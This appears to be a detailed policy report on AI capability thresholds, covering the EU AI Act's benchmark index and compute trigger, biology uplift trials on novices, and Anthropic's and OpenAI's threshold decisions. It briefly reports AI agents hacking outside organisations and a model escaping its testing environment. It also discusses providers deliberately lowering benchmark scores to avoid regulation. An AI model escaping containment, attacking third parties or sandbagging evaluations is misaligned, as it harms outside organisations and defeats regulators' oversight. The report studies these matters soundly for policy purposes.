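Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether errors in the data would change the ranking. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points to the scores, about 96% of pairs of models would have kept their order, judging by the correlation they report. Dropping any one of the four tests had a similarly small effect. But the 33 models ranged from Meta's old Llama 2 to OpenAI's o3-mini, so many pairs were far apart, whereas a regulator mostly needs to separate models that are close together near the threshold.

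The harness caused a much larger error. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese reasoning model, ranked 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens (units of text) before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues flagged the failure and presented the table only as a demonstration. Under the proposal, if providers had to run the tests themselves, the regulator would specify the procedure in detail, including the number of runs and whether the prompt includes worked examples.

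A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to make its model score badly. The proposal would forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower the score. If the regulator got a substantially better score using the provider's stated method, the regulator's result would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers would see the low scores too. That deterrent is weaker if a provider could give the regulator one set of results and advertise another, obtained with a better harness.

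Testing would stop early for weak models to save money. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and the next stage would use cut-offs of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH level 5. Only the remaining models would take the full set of tests, which could include two for AI agents, one on repairing software and one on machine-learning engineering.

### The index with room to spare, and without

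The index works well when models' scores are spread out. Here are three invented models:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 65% | 85% | 92% | 2.73 |
| B | 72% | 50% | 60% | 88% | 1.38 |
| C | 65% | 40% | 45% | 80% | 0.37 |

For model B, the four products are 1.87, 1.64, 1.38 and 1.74, which add up to 6.63. Subtracting 5.25 leaves 1.38. With the threshold at 0.99, A and B are in the class and C is not. If a rerun changed all of a model's scores by one percentage point in the same direction, its index would move by only 0.10. The gaps between the models are at least ten times as large, so a change of that size would not alter their order.

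Now suppose that three newer models are all near the top of every test:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 91% | 93% | 98% | 98% | 4.35 |
| E | 92% | 94% | 98% | 97% | 4.39 |
| F | 90% | 94% | 99% | 98% | 4.38 |

A perfect score on all four tests gives 4.90, so the index cannot rise much further. The models are 0.04 apart, which is less than half the effect of a one-point change in every score. Two more correct answers among the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond would lift D above F.

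Suppose also that F can complete a week-long software project by itself, while D and E cannot. F is clearly the most advanced, but the index ranks E first. If the regulator makes F the reference model, the law will cover E and leave out D for reasons unrelated to their abilities. The old threshold of 0.99 would be no better, since it would cover all three and many weaker models.

The second table is the better guide to today's best models. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that HumanEval was plausibly saturated and that MMLU-Pro soon would be. o3-mini had scored 95.2% on MATH level 5. GPQA-diamond had the most room for improvement, with a top score of 71.7% in their table, but leading models passed 90% before the end of that year.

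Their formal rule counts a test as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. The three highest-ranked models in the table scored 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9% on HumanEval, so the rule would not yet have removed the test from the index, although the researchers doubted its value. Because faulty questions can make a perfect score impossible, the proposal allows the regulator to lower the ceiling at its discretion.

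### Replacing the tests or linking them

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the tests, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. Harder tests would replace saturated ones, perhaps on the advice of an expert group. Some of the new tests might be private, to guard against contamination.

Replacing the tests regularly keeps the index useful but makes the law harder to predict. A developer that starts a long training run can't know which tests will be in force when the model is ready, or what score will trigger the rules. If a test is private, the developer also can't check its own score. The proposal's six-month cycle is also short for the Act's procedure. Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by another three, so their review could take the whole cycle. The Commission could avoid this by putting only the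 method into the delegated act and publishing the tests separately, but more of the rule's content would then be at its discretion.

Each replacement also breaks the series. If the new tests are harder, an index of 1.5 this year may represent more ability than 2.5 did last year. One remedy is to put old and new tests on a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, does this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test at the same time. In simplified form, the expected score is:

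Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

The number *k* describes how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. If *k* is 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 95% on an old test with a difficulty of 100 and 27% on a new test with a difficulty of 140. A model with an ability of 140 should score 98% on the old test and 50% on the new one. The models are 23 points apart on the new test, which is enough to rank them, but only three points apart on the old one, which is barely enough.

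Results from models that have taken both tests link the two by showing how much harder the new one is. A model that took only the new test can then be placed on the same scale as one that took only the old. A legal threshold set at an ability of 130 on that scale could stay in force even after regulators had replaced every test they used to establish it.

This kind of scale creates legal problems. Adding a test or a batch of models changes the estimates, so a model's estimated ability could rise from 129 to 131 with no change in the model. Its provider would then come under new duties partly because of its rivals' results. A provider can apply the formula from the Joint Research Centre study by entering four scores, but to check a linked scale it needs everyone's data and the statistical code. The Commission could give providers a stable target by freezing the estimates for a year at a time,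 but the scale would become less precise at the top as models improved.

Both methods also depend on one number being enough to describe a model's capabilities. In the 33-model table, the main component left 31% of the variation unexplained, and a model that is excellent at programming but mediocre elsewhere could get a middling index. Even with a perfect scale, the Commission would have to decide how far behind the leader a model can be and still count as one of the most advanced.

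Providers face none of these difficulties with a compute threshold, since they can estimate training compute before training starts. The measure proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues better reflects what the Act is meant to cover, but its result comes later and is easier to dispute.

### Risks that general tests leave out

The index measures general ability rather than dangerous skills. That is defensible for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but the provider then has to assess specific dangers. The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists four that they must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

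In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many of 194,955 questions from six popular benchmarks bear on such dangers. The benchmarks included MMLU (the predecessor of MMLU-Pro) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 very hard questions). An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched each question to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code. To check its reliability, human experts labelled 597 of the questions themselves, and the model's labels agreed well with theirs.

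| Capability in the Code | Questions found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack skills | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

By contrast, over 100,000 questions related to a model's tendency to make things up. Most were ordinary factual questions, and Prandi and colleagues treated a wrong answer to them as a sign of this tendency.

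The zeros apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests, as well as specialised tests of dangerous knowledge such as the virology and hacking tests on xAI's list. The total also overstates how much testing takes place, because the 115,700 MMLU questions appear to include some 100,000 practice questions that come with the test. But the count does show that a provider can't meet its duty to assess these risks by reporting scores on popular general benchmarks.

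In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the trigger. He argues that high capability does not always mean high risk, and that a model some way behind the frontier may still help with a cyber or nuclear attack. He therefore proposes a double trigger that combines general capability with benchmarks for particular harms.

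To limit costs, Vanschoren would run the expensive safety tests only on models that reach some level of capability or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This weakens his proposal where it has most to add, because a small model that is unusually good at biology but sold for ordinary purposes might never undergo the test that would reveal the danger. He acknowledges that safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks and considers testing by human experts indispensable.

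### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The Code deals with specific dangers after a model has entered the class. For each of the four named risks, the provider must define "risk tiers", levels of danger that it will use to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though the provider may add the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider also explains what safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models will reach the next one.

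Under the Code, each company defines its own tiers, which it must be able to measure. One company could define a tier as "gives novices meaningful help with a known pathogen", and another as a score on a virology test. So the EU has a single statutory trigger for classifying models as having systemic risk, and each company sets further triggers for the models in that class.

The requirement to include a tier that hasn't been reached prevents one of the failures in xAI's draft, where existing models already scored above the limits. But a company can still add a higher tier whenever its models reach the old one.

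The European Commission expects providers that follow the Code to submit their frameworks and a report on each model to its AI Office, which enforces these rules. The AI Office may therefore see details that the public does not, such as the tiers missing from xAI's published framework.

Following the Code also gives a provider less legal protection than following a formal standard would. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption that a company complies. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

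### An ageing threshold and the first enforcement

The compute threshold drew criticism before enforcement began. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dated from 2023, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The EU amended other parts of the Act that year, but the consolidated text of late July still sets the threshold at 10^25.

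One argument for keeping the current compute threshold for a while is that developers know it, and those whose models are clearly behind the frontier can apply for an exception. But the Commission must decide each application individually under vague criteria, and it will face more of them as more models cross the threshold. Raising the threshold would remove many of those cases at once. It would also exempt highly capable models trained with less compute, unless the Commission designated them one by one.

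The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

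The AI Act's first enforcement test came from accidents rather than a disputed classification. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating. The incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. This matters for the trigger because the Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, but a model can do damage in a laboratory months before release.

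In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report that the Commission had asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The newsletter also covers an open letter to EU leaders from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify figures for compute and test results. A benchmark index would make this problem worse if providers ran the tests, because the Commission would need to check the test harness as well as the score.

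The Commission has at least begun to build that expertise. It announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the 60-member scientific panel had held its first meeting and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, would advise the AI Office on testing.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model on the grounds of its capabilities by early December 2026. It did designate ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, but under the Digital Services Act, which uses a threshold based on the number of users (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The lack of designations under the AI Act is not surprising, because the largest models enter the class through the compute presumption. The power to designate will matter most for a model that matches the frontier but was trained with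 less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would then have to show, with benchmarks or other evidence, that the model is among the most advanced.

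## Trials of whether AI helps novices do biology

The EU's trigger compares models with each other, but many companies' thresholds for biological weapons depend on what a novice could do only with a model's help. Since 2024, researchers have run uplift trials to measure this by having people write attack plans, answer biology questions and grow cells in a laboratory.

### Turning "meaningful uplift to novices" into a measurement

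Researchers have not agreed on who counts as a novice in these trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, gives the example of people with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 to spend. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial whose biology participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but could not have finished a degree in the field. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which accepted adults with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

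These definitions cover different people. A philosophy student who has never taken a biology course could join Active Site's trial but not Amazon's. A recent biology graduate fits the example in the reporting standard but has too much training for Amazon's trial.

What a trial measures also depends on which tools the control group can use. Active Site let its control group use search engines, textbooks and videos, but blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that appear above search results. Both groups could read discussion forums but could not post on them or use email or messaging. The trial therefore compared novices working alone with the internet to novices who also had AI.

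Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they choose a stand-in. Some ask for a written plan. Active Site had participants produce adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease, because the work resembles building a more dangerous virus from its genetic sequence. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether novices could obtain them.

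The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* distinguishes tests of a single bottleneck, such as laboratory skill, from simulations of a large part of an attack. A bottleneck test is useful only if experts have correctly identified the step that stops novices. A simulation depends less on that judgement, but it takes longer and needs enough participants to detect an effect.

Finally, the researchers need a definition of success. After its trial ended, Active Site cut the quantity of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. Its staff did this before they learned which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour one group. If a law had depended on the result, a company or regulator could still have argued for the original figure.

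### Ratios, differences and odds

If 1% of novices succeed with the internet and 3% succeed with a model, the model has tripled the success rate but raised it by only two percentage points. The next table compares this hypothetical result with two others.

| Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3.0 | 2 points | 3.1 |
| 10% | 12% | 1.2 | 2 points | 1.2 |
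| 30% | 90% | 3.0 | 60 points | 21.0 |

If a rule defines meaningful uplift as a doubling of the success rate, the first and third models meet it. If it requires a rise of ten percentage points, only the third does. The percentage-point rise is more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. For 100 attempts, the first model adds two successes and the third adds 60.

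Ratios are also unstable when success is rare. If one person in a control group of 100 succeeds and three do in an AI group of the same size, the ratio is 3. One more lucky success in the control group would cut it to 1.5.

The odds ratio in the last column compares the two groups' odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures. It is close to the ordinary ratio of success rates when success is rare in both groups, but can be far higher when success is common. Researchers often report odds ratios because many statistical models produce them, and readers easily mistake them for ordinary ratios.

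### Trials of attack planning

In 2024 the research institute RAND assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The p-value was 0.64, so a difference at least as large would occur about 64% of the time if the models had no effect. The models dated from summer 2023 and sometimes refused to help.

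OpenAI's study that year had 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students. Those in the AI group used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by an average of 0.25 points for students and 0.88 for PhDs, but neither increase was statistically significant. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

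In 2025 Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that each group had eight to ten people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The indicator lists no comparable trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

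AI for Less Suffering quotes Anthropic as reporting that participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. This was stronger evidence of uplift than RAND or OpenAI had found, and the outside graders made it more credible. But nobody carried out the plans, and performing a step can be harder than describing it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

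Earlier hands-on studies had included at most ten people. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Its staff set goals but provided no protocols, and participants had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to the AI group (77 people) or the internet group (76).

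The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. Both funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling two loops of DNA called plasmids, and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

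AI appeared more useful for growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier on average. The p-value for the difference in success rates was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the p-value was 0.025. A rule requiring statistically significant uplift on this task would have to specify whether to count people who dropped out.

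The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, which included measuring small volumes of liquid and quantifying genetic material. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of uncertainty from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

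Forecasters had expected higher success rates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report that respondents predicted success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with AI, which is five times the actual rate with AI.

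### The same generation of models on a computer

Models of the same generation helped novices far more with computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), participants worked for up to 13 hours on problems from eight benchmarks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternately with and without AI. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with or without AI.

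Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy was about 5% among novices without AI and just over 17% among those with it, a difference of 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Novices with AI outperformed experts using only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, AI raised novices' scores from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. Novices scored lower with AI only on a long virology task, where they scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for the models to contribute.

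A large number of questions can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Asking the same ten people another hundred questions would improve the estimate of how much AI helps them, but would add little information about how much other novices differ from them. Some participants also had experience testing language models, so they may have been better than most novices at using AI.

### Why the results differ

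Both sets of participants could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so a newer generation of models can't explain the gap.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and doing. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Written advice may be a poor way to learn how to keep a sample sterile or recognise healthy cells.

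Novices also fail to use models to their full capability. On one molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs could have helped the models diagnose problems. The trial may understate what a determined attacker could learn, because Active Site barred participants from studying outside the sessions.

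In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found from the participants' chats and notebooks that another cause was the models' frequent wrong advice. To assemble the plasmids, participants first had to choose the right DNA fragments, a problem they could solve on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments. But many of these people had also requested wrong ones, and some then used the wrong combination.

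Only 29 people used both the right fragments and a suitable method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The 29 may have been more able than the others, so better advice might not have given everyone a 41% chance. Still, the reanalysis suggests that lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than it first appeared. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

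*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that lack of laboratory experience is weak protection against misuse because the simplest route needs only basic skills. The cell-growing task gives this argument some support, since more than half of the novices completed it with the internet alone. However, few novices completed all three core tasks, which is evidence against it.

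Moderate help from AI can also be hard to detect when success requires a long sequence of tasks. Suppose an attack has three independent steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three then nearly doubles, from 6.4% to 12.5%, but a trial with 150 people would probably miss the change.

The laboratory trial is the more direct measurement for an outcome threshold about making a weapon. The computer-based results are a good reason to repeat it with newer models, because the novices in 2025 were held back partly by bad advice.

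### Trials in 2026

Amazon's trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, each meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group planned without the model, a second planned with it, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise the plan. This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group had written them.

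Gupta and colleagues found that, by one measure, instructions in all four fields were as good as an expert's. But they confirmed material uplift (a statistically significant improvement large enough to matter) only for radiological weapons. The same model could therefore meet a threshold for "expert-level instructions" in biology but not one for uplift.

Anthropic has run virology trials with trained biologists. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that participants using that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This is evidence of rapid improvement in planning, but not of uplift to novices, because an expert may notice bad advice that a novice would follow, or may already know most of what the model could teach.

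### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two success rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the term in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09, or 0.1375. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.0025 gives 431 people per group, or about 860 in total.

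| Success without the model | Success with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | about 760 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 20% | about 70 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |

Active Site's trial had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other, which would have been enough to detect the rise it planned for, from 18.8% to 40.4%. It used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with that test would take about 340 people per group.

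The internet group's actual success rate of 6.6% made the trial much less sensitive. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI (a success rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (about 17%).

Trials that grade plans can use fewer people than pass-or-fail trials because a score carries more information. But with ten people per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average scores only if the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary). Anthropic's 2025 trial had groups of that size, so it could detect a very large benefit, but a null result would have been weak evidence against a smaller one.

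### What a null result can show

Active Site's trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not increase novices' success fivefold, because the confidence interval for the main result ends at 2.62. The trial can't show whether the models doubled novices' success, so it doesn't establish that AI gave them no help. Whether it rules out meaningful help therefore depends on how large an increase counts as meaningful.

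Nor would a complete absence of successes prove that a model is safe. If none of 77 people had succeeded, the true success rate could still have been almost 4%. (Dividing three by the number of participants gives a good approximation of the upper limit.)

A rule can count this uncertainty for or against the developer. Under Amazon's definition, uplift is material only if it is statistically significant, so a model tested in a small trial would be unlikely to cross the threshold. A regulator could instead require the developer to show that the whole confidence interval for uplift is below a stated limit. Developers would then have a reason to run larger trials, but a harmless model could trigger the duty because its trial was too small.

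Positive results can be misleading too. If researchers test for uplift in four unrelated fields and the model helps in none of them, there is a 19% chance that at least one result will be significant at the 5% level. Gupta and colleagues recommend setting the criteria in advance and separating preliminary signals from confirmed findings.

### Why an outcome threshold can age

The phrase "meaningful uplift to novices" doesn't specify a test that models could saturate, but the baseline can change even if the wording doesn't. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone and that three successive models raise the rate to 8%, 12% and 17%. If the threshold is a gain of ten percentage points over the internet-only rate, the third model crosses it. If the control group for each later model uses the previous model instead, the gains are three, four and five points, so no model crosses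 the threshold even though the success rate has more than tripled.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also compares a new model with existing ones. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Reflection AI rated its biological risk "Limited", meaning, among other things, that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The company's stated aim was to avoid adding risk "beyond what is already in the ecosystem". It ran biology benchmarks on Beam and 12 other open models. On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored highest at 61%, 0.3 percentage points ahead of the next model, GLM-5.2.

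The argument for this baseline is sensible, since people would still have the other models if Beam were withheld. But comparing models does not show how much Beam helps a novice who would otherwise have no AI, and the next developer can use Beam as the baseline for its own model. Reflection AI also acknowledges that several of these benchmarks do not directly measure how much a model improves a user's laboratory work.

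A control group that uses the internet without AI represents fewer and fewer real people. Active Site had to use firewalls to keep AI away from its control group, and four of the 76 members still reported using it occasionally. Amazon defines uplift by comparing the model with "other publicly available research or tools", which could include a free chatbot, but its control group had an ordinary search engine.

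The model in a trial can also become outdated before the results appear. Developers launched four new frontier models during Active Site's trial, according to a researcher who helped run it (METR, 2026). A team of four spent more than a year on the project, and the results came out about six months after the last session. The results are still evidence about mid-2025 models, but a regulator deciding on a 2026 model would have to guess how much had changed.

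### Fixed baselines and repeated trials

One remedy is to specify the baseline in the threshold, for example as the internet without generative AI. Each new model would then be compared with the same baseline, regardless of how many other models were already available. METR points out that Active Site's trial helped settle a dispute about what novices can do unaided, which makes later results easier to interpret.

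Reusing the old control group's results would save money but weaken the comparison, because next year's volunteers may be more skilled and another laboratory may have better equipment. Even a new internet-only group would include people who had already learned some biology from chatbots. A trial could have two control groups, one with the internet alone and one with widely available AI. Comparing the new model's users with the first group would measure the total help that AI gives, and comparing them with the second would measure what the new model adds. This would require recruiting 50% more people than a trial with one control group.

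A rule could also limit the success rate of novices who use the model, without comparing it to a baseline, but this makes sense only for a task that novices rarely complete without AI. On the cell-growing task, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded without AI, so even a useless model would exceed a 50% limit.

A trial of an old model does not show how much a new model helps novices, even if the baseline is fixed. METR therefore proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months, or a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. Developers would still run benchmarks on each release, and the trials would show whether those benchmarks predict what novices can do.

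Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which seems affordable next to METR's cost estimates for two biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. At the same cost per person, a trial with 860 people would cost almost $11 million, but the real figure should be lower because most of the costs are fixed. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. It also says that adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place, but dividing the same participants among more models would reduce the statistical power of each comparison.

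METR accepts the gap between trials only if a developer can still correct its decision. Developers can tighten the safeguards on a model they run on their own servers when a later trial finds more uplift than expected, but they can't recall copies of a model once they have released its weights, so a trial of that model would have to finish before release.

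## How Anthropic and OpenAI decided that a threshold had been crossed

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each had to classify a new model before anyone had run a trial large enough to show how much the model helped novices. Both added stronger biological safeguards, though both said they had not shown their model to be dangerous. They have since had to judge how much AI is speeding up their own research, which is even harder to measure.

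### Two definitions of help

Anthropic makes these decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI under its Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces both biological thresholds. Anthropic's, quoted earlier, is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's threshold for its "High" level was the ability to give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats.

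OpenAI compares that assistance with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's wording included no baseline, and neither company quantified "significantly" or "meaningful".

Anthropic required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for a model over the threshold. These make misuse harder and guard against theft by sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the next level, "Critical", needs them during development too.

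At both companies, insiders decide whether a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff to recommend a classification. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, made the final decision.

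### Acting without proof

Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 protections before it had a model that needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not required them but that Anthropic's next models might. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to have them.

Anthropic announced that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required ASL-3. In the company's trial of attack planning, participants with Opus 4 had scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out the capability in its earlier models but could not rule it out in Opus 4. Its policy required the ASL-3 safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

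OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. It added monitors to screen conversations about biology, and penalties for accounts that misuse the product. OpenAI had already described an earlier system, deep research, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

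OpenAI defines High by what a model can do, and the definition has no provision for cases where that is uncertain. OpenAI's decision therefore depended more on discretion than Anthropic's, although both companies reached the same result.

### How the burden of proof changes the trigger

Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in safeguards because they could not show that their model was safe. This condition is easier to meet than one requiring that the model give novices significant help. It also depends on the quality of the evidence, so a trial that is too small can be enough to trigger the safeguards.

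Outsiders therefore learn little about a model from such a decision. A reader who knew only that Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections could not tell whether it would help a novice make a weapon. Sixteen months later, Anthropic was firmer about Claude Mythos 5.1. It judged in the model's *System Card* (2026) that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon.

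### Tests that could only rule a danger out

Before 2025, developers relied heavily on proxy tests, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, to show that their models were below the thresholds. A model that fails this test is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the whole procedure. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model can do so, because it may find the mistake and still be a poor guide.

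Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous capability, that a dangerous model passes the test 95% of the time, and that a harmless one passes 50% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 32%. Once harmless models also pass 95% of the time, the test provides no information, because the chance stays at 20% whether the model passes or fails.

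Companies therefore lost their main evidence that a model was safe, but they still had no proof that it was dangerous. They could run harder tests or uplift trials, or act as if the model had the capability.

The same problem is now emerging at Anthropic's second biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic gave teams demanding research problems, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no submission had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model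 often misjudged how novel an idea was.

Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety documents in detail, agreed but complained that nobody outside the company knew what higher number would have changed its decision.

### A threshold for the pace of research

Both companies also have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. They worry that models which improve their successors could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them.

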